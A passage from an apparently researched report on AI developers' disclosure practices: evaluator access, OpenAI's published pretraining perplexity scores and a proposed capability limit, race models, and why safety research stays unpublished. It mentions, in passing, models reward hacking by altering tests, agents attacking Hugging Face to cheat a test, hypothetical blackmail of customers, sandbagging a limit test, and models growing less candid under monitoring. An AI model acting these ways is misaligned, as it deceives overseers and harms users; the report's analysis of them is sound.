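It protects trade secrets less reliably. Suppose one of the ten readers also advises a competitor. The agreement forbids her to pass on the method, but she can't forget it when the competitor asks which experiments look promising, and OpenAI would find it hard to prove that her advice came from its records. One such reader is enough to give the secret to the company OpenAI most wants to keep it from. If that company has the best models, the leak could also advance the frontier.

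Adding readers makes the check more thorough but increases this risk. If each reader independently has a 2% chance of giving the secret away, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, with ten readers. With twenty it is about 33%. (The 2% is invented.)

A ladder therefore needs rules about who the readers are as well as what they may see. The proposed ban on working for two AI companies at once would help. It would be fairly easy to follow if it applied only to individuals, since an organisation such as METR could send different people to different companies. But a ban on whole organisations could prevent the same evaluator from comparing several companies' models, and there may not be enough skilled evaluators to give each company its own.

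Companies may also hesitate to adopt the code first. Navaie treats this as a coordination problem, because a company that adopts it alone could be at a disadvantage. The disadvantage comes more from the risk to trade secrets than from faster AI progress, because a company that reveals its secrets to evaluators takes a risk that its competitors avoid, while everyone shares the effects of faster progress.

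Someone also has to decide which level each piece of information belongs on. A company that decided alone could keep an embarrassing result from the public by calling it a trade secret. This danger is realistic because scientists at Google DeepMind said that their company held back papers that made its own models look weak. Navaie proposes a procedure for ruling on dangerous information, and claims of commercial secrecy need one too.

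The first page of METR's report states, without revealing any secrets, whether the evaluators think OpenAI removed anything important that the text doesn't acknowledge. Readers would have more reason to trust such a statement from someone who had seen the full report and didn't need OpenAI's permission to investigate the next incident.

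## OpenAI's release of its own pretraining figures

In August 2026, OpenAI cut even the size of its agents' budgets from METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. Three months later, it volunteered figures that competitors would find much more interesting. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki showed in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) how well the company's models since GPT-3.5 had learned to predict text during pretraining, the long first stage of training. Leading developers usually guard such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki published them because he wants AI companies to agree on a capability limit that none will exceed until they can monitor their models better.

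### How to calculate perplexity

A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. To test it, researchers show it text that it did not train on and record the probability it gave to each token that actually followed. If those probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the model's perplexity, as Lambert explains in *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, is:

perplexity = (1/*p*₁ × 1/*p*₂ × … × 1/*p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

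OpenAI reports the logarithm of this number, which equals the average loss that pretraining is meant to reduce, so lower is better. The table shows the calculation for two invented models reading "The train was late", with each word as one token.

| Word | Model A's probability | Model B's probability |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| train | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| was | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| late | 0.25 | 0.5 |
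| All four multiplied | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Perplexity | 3.16 | 2.24 |
| Log-perplexity | 1.15 | 0.80 |

In effect, model A is choosing among about three words each time. A single confident mistake raises perplexity sharply. If model A had given "train" a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.1, its perplexity would have been 10.

### What OpenAI published

OpenAI tested its models on some of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. Pachocki linked several scores to abilities that appeared at about those levels. The middle column follows from the first if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as researchers usually do.

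| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What Pachocki linked to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, which could make good use of a chain of thought |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model that began solving open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Abilities that he expects but cannot name |

The graph covers 13 models. In the METR post *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one, though the new rate is based on a few models from one year, which is not much to extrapolate from.

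Pachocki explains the faster progress only in a footnote. He attributes it mostly to long-term investments in research and computing and less to automation, although AI had made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models. The essay doesn't give the models' size, the computation they needed, their training data or their architecture, so it would be of little help to a competitor trying to reproduce the results.

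The scores reveal something about OpenAI's strategy that it had never shown its competitors so plainly. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz noticed that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. He concluded that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from reasoning and from training after pretraining, and that pretraining started to improve again with GPT-5.3.

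That conclusion depends on the scores being comparable. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the graph may not correct for this. If the newer tokens are longer on average, each one is harder to predict, and the later models look worse than they are. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspected that the shape of the curve was a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubted that explanation but said OpenAI had admitted that the sample of test text was small.

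### How a limit would work

Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to go beyond a certain level, defined by perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He gave a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring as an example. As PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out, he did not suggest a first limit or a date.

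Suppose the limit were 0.70. A developer whose new model scored 0.72 could continue, but one planning a training run that would reach 0.69 would have to wait. Developers can often predict this in advance by extrapolating a large model's loss from small ones, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. A limit on perplexity would also cover improvements that a limit on computing power would miss. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, which is why a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, preferred a limit on perplexity.

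There are several ways this could go wrong, and Pachocki acknowledged most of them:

- Companies split text differently. If another tokenizer treated "was late" as one token, model A's log-perplexity would rise from 1.15 to 1.54 even if it found the sentence exactly as likely as before. Dividing by the length of the text instead would avoid this. The sentence has 18 characters, so the result would be 0.37 bits per character under either tokenizer.
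- Perplexity leaves out what a model gains from reasoning. A developer that reached the limit could spend its money on reasoning instead and keep making its models more capable, much as OpenAI did between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some text is unpredictable. If the floor is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes more than a third of the avoidable error. If it is 0.30, the same step removes about an eighth.
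- Nobody can say in advance which abilities will appear at which score. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made this point about the whole graph, and it means that the first limit would be largely a guess.

PYMNTS also cites Google DeepMind researchers who warn that low perplexity doesn't prove accuracy. For example, suppose two questions each have two possible answers. One model gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 both times, so its best guess is always right, and its perplexity is 1.96. Another gives the right answers probabilities of 0.99 and 0.45, so it gets the second question wrong, but its perplexity is only 1.50.

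A limit would also give a company close to it a reason to cheat by scoring badly on the test, whereas companies usually want to score well. If the test used code, the company could leave most code out of pretraining and teach it to the model afterwards. An agreement would need several kinds of test text, and probably inspectors who could see the training data.

### The replies

Mowshowitz reproduces replies to the essay. Sam Altman called it the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while, and METR's Ajeya Cotra hoped other companies would do the same. Microsoft did so almost at once, when Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, reported that its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819, close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

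Microsoft could make the comparison because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and OpenAI let it use the test text. Suleyman called this a special case and said other companies might need new tests and a measure based on text length.

In October, Microsoft had also published details of how it trained what is apparently the same model. According to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026), the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which it uses 80 billion for each token, and pretraining took 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. That is 608,000 chip-days. With both companies' disclosures, a competitor can estimate what it takes to match GPT-5.6 Sol's pretraining, which OpenAI's essay alone did not allow. The disclosures still leave out the data, and OpenAI may have needed more or less computing than Microsoft did.

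Anthropic and Google had not published equivalent scores when Mowshowitz called on them to do so on November 30. Nathan Calvin, the policy advocate, argued that OpenAI's release showed the numbers couldn't be that commercially sensitive. This argument is weak, because OpenAI acknowledged that publishing gave competitors a clearer picture of its position. The release shows only that OpenAI thought publishing was worth that disadvantage. Calvin also suspected that METR had already seen Anthropic's scores for a report that Anthropic redacted, though he said he had no inside information.

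Anthropic may also have had a legal reason not to publish such a number. It had recently sold shares to the public, and Mowshowitz thought securities law made publishing it risky before December 14, when the quiet period after the sale ends. Investors could ask why the figure had not been in the prospectus. This reason is unrelated to competitors' use of the number or to the pace of AI.

The Spanish technology site Xataka was more sceptical. *OpenAI le ha puesto un número a la inteligencia de sus modelos* suggested that OpenAI also wanted to stay in the news and become the standard against which others measure themselves. That is plausible, since the steep part of the curve is good publicity. But a company interested only in publicity could have left out the flat part by starting the graph in 2026.

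### Does knowing a competitor's level make a race more dangerous?

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied this question with a mathematical model. Two states race to build a powerful technology that could cause a disaster for both:

1. Each state starts with a research capability, *x*, that it can't change.
2. It chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety costs speed, so its performance in the race is *k* = *x* − *s*.
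3. The state with the better performance is more likely to win. The first state's chance is *e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂)).
4. The winner uses the technology. It works with probability *s*, and otherwise disaster strikes both states.

If the winner succeeds, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *η*, where *η* measures how much the two dislike losing to each other. In a disaster, both get 0.

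The most important number is *m*, which Emery-Xu and colleagues call decisiveness. If one state's performance is 0.1 better, it wins 52% of the time when *m* is 1, 65% when *m* is 6 and 99% when *m* is 50. When *m* is low, luck matters so much that cutting corners on safety hardly helps a state win.

When each state knows only its own capability, weak states are the main danger, because they think they are behind and cut corners on safety. If both capabilities are public, a state that is far behind can see that racing is pointless, but two states that are close together both cut corners. In the extreme case where the state with even the slightest advantage always wins, the leader's safety is the gap between the two capabilities divided by *η*, up to a maximum of 1. With *η* at 0.9, the risk of disaster is zero for a gap of 0.9, 50% for a gap of 0.45, and 90% for a gap of 0.09.

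Public knowledge therefore lowers the average risk in some races and raises it in others. In the researchers' main example, with *η* at 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when *m* is higher. The earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which openness about capabilities made the race worse, assumed that the better performer always wins. In a summary for general readers, Emery-Xu and colleagues concluded that revealing capabilities is harmful only in highly decisive races.

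They illustrated both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet Union boasted about missiles it didn't have, hoping to discourage the Americans. The United States believed it was behind and built faster, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 was a real demonstration by a close competitor, and the first American satellite followed four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. These cases fit the model well, but they don't test it, because the researchers chose them as illustrations.

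The model only partly applies to OpenAI's release. In the model, capabilities are fixed, so a state can't learn from its competitor's success or raise money because of it. This assumption rules out the field speeding up. Both capabilities also become public together in the model, whereas the public now knows OpenAI's and Microsoft's levels but not Anthropic's or Google's. A company that knows its own scores can perhaps compare itself roughly with OpenAI, but OpenAI can't make the same comparison.

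It is also unclear how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when researchers understand how effort leads to success, as when they improve an existing technology. Pretraining seems to fit. Pachocki thinks AI could produce a flood of improvements to pretraining as soon as 2027. If a small lead let one company reach that point first, the lead might grow quickly, and publishing levels is dangerous in that kind of race. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including theirs.

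### Christiano's case for sharing

Paul Christiano addressed the effect on speed more directly in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), which defended the publication of AI agent tests by ARC Evals, later METR. He argued that developers who underestimate a model won't guard it well enough and may wrongly assume that it can't tell a test from real use, and that governments respond largely to what AI can do. He thought a realistic improvement in understanding could reduce the risk by tens of percent.

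He accepted that the same information can speed up AI. People who had underestimated the models might invest more, and better tests might give researchers ideas. His wild guess was that the benefits were still five to ten times as large as this harm. Those who push AI forward fastest already know their models well, so published results mostly inform everyone else. He also expected early investment to use up easy improvements that would otherwise come later. For AI agents, he guessed that speeding up progress by one day now would slow it by half a day later, when a day would be worth about twice as much, so the loss and the gain would cancel out.

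The first of these reasons applies only partly to OpenAI's figures. OpenAI's engineers already knew its scores, but engineers at other companies knew only their own, and they are the people best able to act on OpenAI's. Ordinary readers learned that progress had sped up, which is useful, but a government can't learn from a perplexity score whether a model can break into a power station. It could learn that from tests of what agents can do, which are what Christiano had in mind.

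His argument about timing has held up less well. In 2023, he could treat the dangerous period as some way off. If Pachocki is right about 2027, the days that might be lost by publishing now are the valuable ones, and there may be little time left to regain any of them.

The essay can encourage investment without containing a method. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), Raschka welcomed the figures as finally giving evidence from a closed laboratory that pretraining still works. That evidence would be useful to a developer choosing between a larger pretraining run and more work on reasoning, and to the developer's investors. Emery-Xu and colleagues briefly mention the danger of encouraging investment as a reason states hide even early demonstrations of a new technology.

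How much the release mattered depends on what other developers already believed. They could see that OpenAI's 2026 models were much better than its earlier ones, but not whether pretraining was responsible. The largest companies also had their own results to go by. The figures probably surprised smaller developers more, but few of those developers could afford to act on them soon.

### What Anthropic published instead

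Two months before Pachocki's essay, Anthropic published a different measure of its progress, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "led" under human supervision. It reported that this share rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so outsiders can't easily check them or calculate the same figure for another company.

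As with the perplexity scores, competitors can't learn the method behind the 26% figure, including which tasks Claude led or how Anthropic organised the work. But the figure gives the public a more direct idea than the scores do of how much AI research people still do themselves, and it may do more to encourage competitors. A company that learns that AI leads about a quarter of the work at Anthropic has a reason to automate its own research. Anthropic was cautious about demonstrating capabilities in 2023 because of a similar concern about encouraging competitors.

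Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, considered what companies should reveal about the models they use for important work of their own, particularly AI research. They want companies to disclose these models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. For each category they also list what could go wrong:

| What the company discloses | Main risks |
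|---|---|
| Capabilities | Competitors learn its research strategy, or hear of a new pretraining run early; they speed up their own research in response |
| Uses | Competitors learn how it works or find new uses for their own models; the public or regulators object to how little people supervise the AI |
| Safeguards | Attackers, or a misaligned model, learn how to get past them |
| Governance | The company looks careless, or stops examining itself closely for fear of what it would have to publish |

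The first row involves both worries. Charnock and colleagues considered a company that reveals it has moved much of its computing power to internal use. Competitors would learn something about its strategy and might feel they had to move theirs too. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by publishing summaries, delaying publication, or giving the details only to regulators and evaluators who agree to keep them confidential. They recommend a report at least every 90 days.

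OpenAI could have used some of these methods. It could have published only the change since GPT-4, which would have shown the acceleration without the absolute scores, or given the scores to METR and let METR describe the trend. Neither would have suited Pachocki's purpose as well, because companies can't agree on a limit, such as 0.70, if none of them will disclose their scores. Once they had agreed on a limit, though, they could report their scores privately to an evaluator, which would need to announce only whether each company was above or below it.

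### A real secret, but no recipe

The release disclosed proprietary information. It told competitors where OpenAI's models stood, including an internal one that goes beyond GPT-6.2 Astra. This is more useful to them than the width of an old model, because it helps them judge whether they are behind and which stage of training to spend money on. OpenAI understood this and published anyway, citing safety as its reason.

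The essay probably sped up the field only slightly. It contains no technique, so it could do so only by leading companies to spend more on pretraining. If it led to a common limit, that would slow the field much more than the essay sped it up. So far, one other company has published its score in response, but the essay has not led to a limit.

The size of the effect depends partly on whether, and by how much, OpenAI leads Anthropic and Google in pretraining, which outsiders don't know. The essay revealed little about what is possible to either company if it already has a base model as good as OpenAI's best, but if OpenAI is well ahead, the essay showed both how much room there is to improve. If Mowshowitz is right about the law, Anthropic could start to respond after December 14.

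## What staff accounts and publication counts say about the reasons

Jakub Pachocki explained at length why he was publishing OpenAI's pretraining scores, but companies rarely explain why they haven't published something. The cases that become public may be unusual, because reporters hear mostly about disputes. Broader evidence comes from current and former employees, who have described what usually happens to safety research at their companies, and from researchers who have counted the papers that companies publish.

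### What OpenAI's staff have said

In July 2025 Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote that many people there worked on safety, mostly on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and biological weapons. He said OpenAI did not publish most of this work. He thought it should publish more, but didn't say why it hadn't.

Leo Gao, who was working on alignment at OpenAI, gave a compatible account in an online discussion of French-Owen's remarks. He said that OpenAI published most of its research on existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He said the unpublished work was usually about practical risks, and that he had never met resistance to publishing on existential risk.

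Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, replied that he had faced pushback on several projects. Gao then accepted that his own experience was probably unusual. He said that, based on what people he trusted had told him, OpenAI had probably blocked a number of papers on the subject. *On closed-door AI safety research*, which collects accounts like these, also quotes Gao as saying that he was better than most people at ignoring pushback.

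| Who | Claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| French-Owen | OpenAI doesn't publish most of its safety work | First-hand impression, without figures |
| Gao | He never met resistance | First-hand |
| Gao | OpenAI has probably blocked some papers on existential risk | Second-hand |
| Gao | Practical safety work stays unpublished because OpenAI cares more about products | His guess |
| Adler | He met resistance on several projects | First-hand, without details |
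| Former OpenAI policy researcher, unnamed | Getting approval became harder over several years | First-hand, relayed by the post |
| Another former OpenAI employee, unnamed | The Superalignment team could mostly publish freely | Relayed by the post; OpenAI has since disbanded the team |

Adler's account and Gao's can both be true, because a company can block a few papers while most of its researchers notice nothing. Adler didn't say what the papers contained or what reason he was given. But a paper that draws attention to existential risk doesn't have to include a secret or a useful method, so resistance to the subject itself looks more like concern about reputation.

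The unnamed policy researcher said it was "much harder" to publish a policy problem without a solution. Either of the two worries would make a reviewer stricter about solutions, because competitors could copy a solution and the field could use it. A problem without a solution mainly makes the company look bad, so this account also suggests that reviewers were concerned about the company's image.

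### Usefulness as a merit

Gao also wrote that OpenAI explicitly encourages safety work that is useful for capabilities. His colleagues counted usefulness for capabilities in a project's favour, and were generally confused when he said that safety work should preferably not advance them.

If Gao is right, fear of speeding up the field probably didn't stop many safety papers at OpenAI in 2025, because people with that fear would hesitate to do such work at all, even if the results stayed secret. But he was describing how colleagues judged projects, which is different from how reviewers judge papers. A reviewer can be pleased that a method improves OpenAI's models and want to keep it from Google for that reason. Some reviewers may also share the view Joshua Achiam later expressed about Astra, that publishing such methods gives too many people access to advanced capabilities.

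The preference Gao described could even increase secrecy. If OpenAI favours safety projects that improve its models, more of its safety results will be worth hiding from competitors. One commenter on the closed-door post suspected that this already affects scalable oversight, which is research on ways to supervise AI on tasks that people can't easily check. The commenter thought companies wouldn't want to publish such work by default because it is so useful for capabilities. That is conjecture, and Anthropic did publish Constitutional AI, which also reduces the need for human supervision.

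Gao's remark is still the best direct evidence on this point, though it comes from one employee. It also predates Pachocki's call for a limit on capabilities, so attitudes at OpenAI may have changed.

### Work that nobody writes up

A lot of safety research probably stays inside companies because writing a good paper takes weeks and staff are short of time. The closed-door post discusses several selfish motives for secrecy, but its author thinks ordinary causes like this one explain most unpublished safety work.

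An unnamed Anthropic researcher told the author in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even if that hurt it commercially, although it did not publish everything. Another said in 2025 that researchers were "generally very free to publish things", and that teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of publishing it. In the quoted part of that conversation, the second researcher mentioned only those two considerations, but the author had the impression that Anthropic also considered commercial harm and dual-use risks. Those risks could include speeding up AI, which is Anthropic's official reason for withholding capabilities research.

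According to Gao, people at OpenAI were rewarded more for putting safety measures into use than for writing papers. This would affect practical safety work most. For example, a filter that catches messages about self-harm can take months to build and protect many users without containing a discovery that a journal would publish.

But a publication policy can also add to the effort a paper takes. If a paper takes four weeks to write and another four to get approved, a team that would have spent four weeks on it may not be willing to spend eight. The team may then drop the paper even though nobody refused permission, and its members could truthfully say they had no time. Nicholas Carlini got his papers out of Google DeepMind by forcing them through, and less determined colleagues may have given up.

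Researchers sometimes have a safety reason not to publish, because models learn from text on the internet, including papers about models. A model trained on descriptions of how researchers study its private reasoning might become less candid in that reasoning. This concern is separate from worries about competitors and the pace of AI.

### Would a company share a cure for cheating?

A model told to fix a program until it passes a set of tests will sometimes alter the tests, or write code that recognises them and returns the expected answers. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, because the model gets the reward without doing the work. If a company found a training method that reliably stopped it, there would be economic arguments both for and against expecting the company to publish the method.

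The argument that Anthropic would publish its safety research is that one company's safety failures can hurt its competitors. When ChatGPT can't solve a customer's problem, Anthropic can easily show that Claude can, and the customer switches. But if ChatGPT blackmails the customer, Anthropic will struggle to prove that Claude is safer, because such failures are rare, and the customer may give up on AI altogether. Anthropic therefore gains by helping OpenAI prevent such failures. The same reasoning implies that companies will spend too little on safety, because competitors get part of the benefit. The person who proposed this argument admitted that it might be completely wrong.

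*On closed-door AI safety research* predicts the opposite, that companies will keep such methods secret because business customers want a reliable model and a company that gave away the method would lose that selling point. The post gives reducing reward hacking as an example of a safety improvement that makes a model more useful.

Which argument applies depends largely on how often customers see the failure. In an invented example, one model cheats on 10% of programming tasks and another on 2%. A customer who gave each model 100 tasks would see about ten cases of cheating from the first and two from the second, and would probably notice the difference. If the failure were instead blackmail, at invented rates of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 500,000, the customer would have about a 0.1% chance of seeing even one case from the worse model after 100 tasks. Commercially, cheating on tests is much more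 like a lack of skill than like blackmail, so the company would probably keep the fix secret.

Another commenter on the post reached a similar conclusion, arguing that customers will pay to avoid everyday faults but have little reason to pay one supplier more for slightly reducing the risk of human extinction, since everyone shares that risk. On this view, companies would share research on catastrophes and keep research on everyday reliability to themselves. That matches Gao's account of what OpenAI publishes, though the low reward for writing up practical work would produce the same pattern.

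The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were mostly trying to learn how to cheat on a test, so a method that stops everyday cheating might also prevent a public disaster. A company that feared another such incident enough might share the method despite the commercial loss. If it didn't, outsiders couldn't tell whether it was protecting a valuable secret or trying not to speed up the field, since publishing the method would both give away the secret and help the field.

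The closed-door post cites a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues, who interviewed people in the self-driving car industry about why companies rarely share crash data. The interviewees regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage, and some feared that the data would reveal how their systems worked. This is some evidence for the prediction that companies keep safety knowledge to themselves when it helps them sell their products. But self-driving car companies face more pressure over safety than chatbot makers do, because people can easily blame a crash on one company, and the companies can't put their cars on the road until they have shown that the cars are safe.

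### What the counts include

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) counted papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. They found the papers in OpenAlex, a public database, and on Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. From the titles and abstracts, and with the help of an OpenAI model, they identified 1,178 of the 9,439 papers as work on safety or reliability.

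They then divided the credit for each paper. If two of its four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got half a paper and half the citations. The table covers all generative AI research, including safety.

| Institution | Papers | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 11,973 |
| Meta | 64 | 12,584 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 |
| Six universities together | 3,578 | 78,858 |

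Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. This difference could arise because the companies withheld capabilities research but released safety research, or because they did more safety research.

Publication output fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. Strauss and colleagues suggest that DeepMind may have published less for competitive reasons, but they also mention its new responsibility for building Gemini. The timing fits Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*, which reported in February 2024 that top AI companies were asking employees to keep results secret and sometimes to stop publishing. Semafor attributed this to the commercial race that ChatGPT had intensified. Neither source mentions a wish to slow AI down.

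Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "hallucinations" and "coding errors", and counted 24 papers on accuracy from companies and 28 from universities. Universities published more than twice as many papers overall, so accuracy made up a larger share of the companies' papers. That is some evidence against the idea that companies keep all their work on reliability to themselves, but they may have published only a tenth of it. In a search for terms covering reward hacking, flattery, persuasion and addiction, they found only 6 papers from companies and 16 from universities, too few to conclude much from.

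Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards, although OpenAI used the GPT-4 system card to explain a safety training technique. Their figures omit the InstructGPT paper's roughly 13,000 citations, which would have raised OpenAI's citation total by nearly three-quarters.

A 2026 study led by John Ioannidis of Stanford covers far more companies. According to Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers*, his team examined 317 AI start-ups valued at more than $1 billion. For 166 of them, or 52%, the team found no papers from 1998 to 2025 in which the start-up had led the research. Sixteen companies accounted for 60% of the papers and 92% of the citations. OpenAI, which now has about 4,500 employees, had 39% of the citations, but only eight of its researchers had written five or more papers.

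The study, which has not yet passed peer review, provides little information about safety in particular because it counts AI research of every kind, and many of the start-ups may do no safety research that they could publish. The team found practically no correlation (0.017) between a company's valuation and its number of papers. Investors may therefore give little weight to publications, but a comparison of such different companies can't show what the inventor of a particular safety method would lose by publishing it.

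### What data would reveal the reasons

Both studies count only published papers, so they leave out the unpublished research that matters most here. Suppose one company completes 25 safety studies in a year and publishes 20 because it has no time to write up the other five. Another completes 100 and publishes 20 because it blocks the other 80 to protect its products. A publication count would record 20 papers for each company. Ioannidis's team acknowledges that it couldn't include research that circulated only inside a company.

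The closed-door post calls for a study comparing publication rates for safety research and other research over time. To explain the rates, researchers would also need a list of the studies each company had completed. For each one, the list would have to record whether anyone asked to publish it, what the reviewers decided and why, and whether the company used the result. The post also suggests letting outside auditors see all of a company's safety research under a confidentiality agreement. They could compare the unpublished studies with what each reason predicts:

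| Main reason | What most of the unpublished studies would be |
|---|---|
| Protecting secrets | Methods that the company uses and its competitors lack |
| Fear of speeding up the field | Powerful methods, including some that wouldn't help any competitor |
| Reputation | Unflattering results, even ones that reveal no method |
| Effort | Smaller results that nobody submitted for review |

Auditors would need to judge the contents rather than rely on the company's labels. They could also compare studies completed shortly before and shortly after a change of rules, such as Google DeepMind's introduction of a six-month embargo. If only methods used in Gemini took longer to appear, the company was probably using the embargo to protect secrets. If unflattering tests of Gemini also stopped appearing, concern for its reputation probably played a part.

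A list of completed studies would still miss those that researchers abandoned because they expected a refusal. Companies could include some of these by registering each study when it begins, as medical researchers do with clinical trials, but they would still have no record of studies that nobody proposed.
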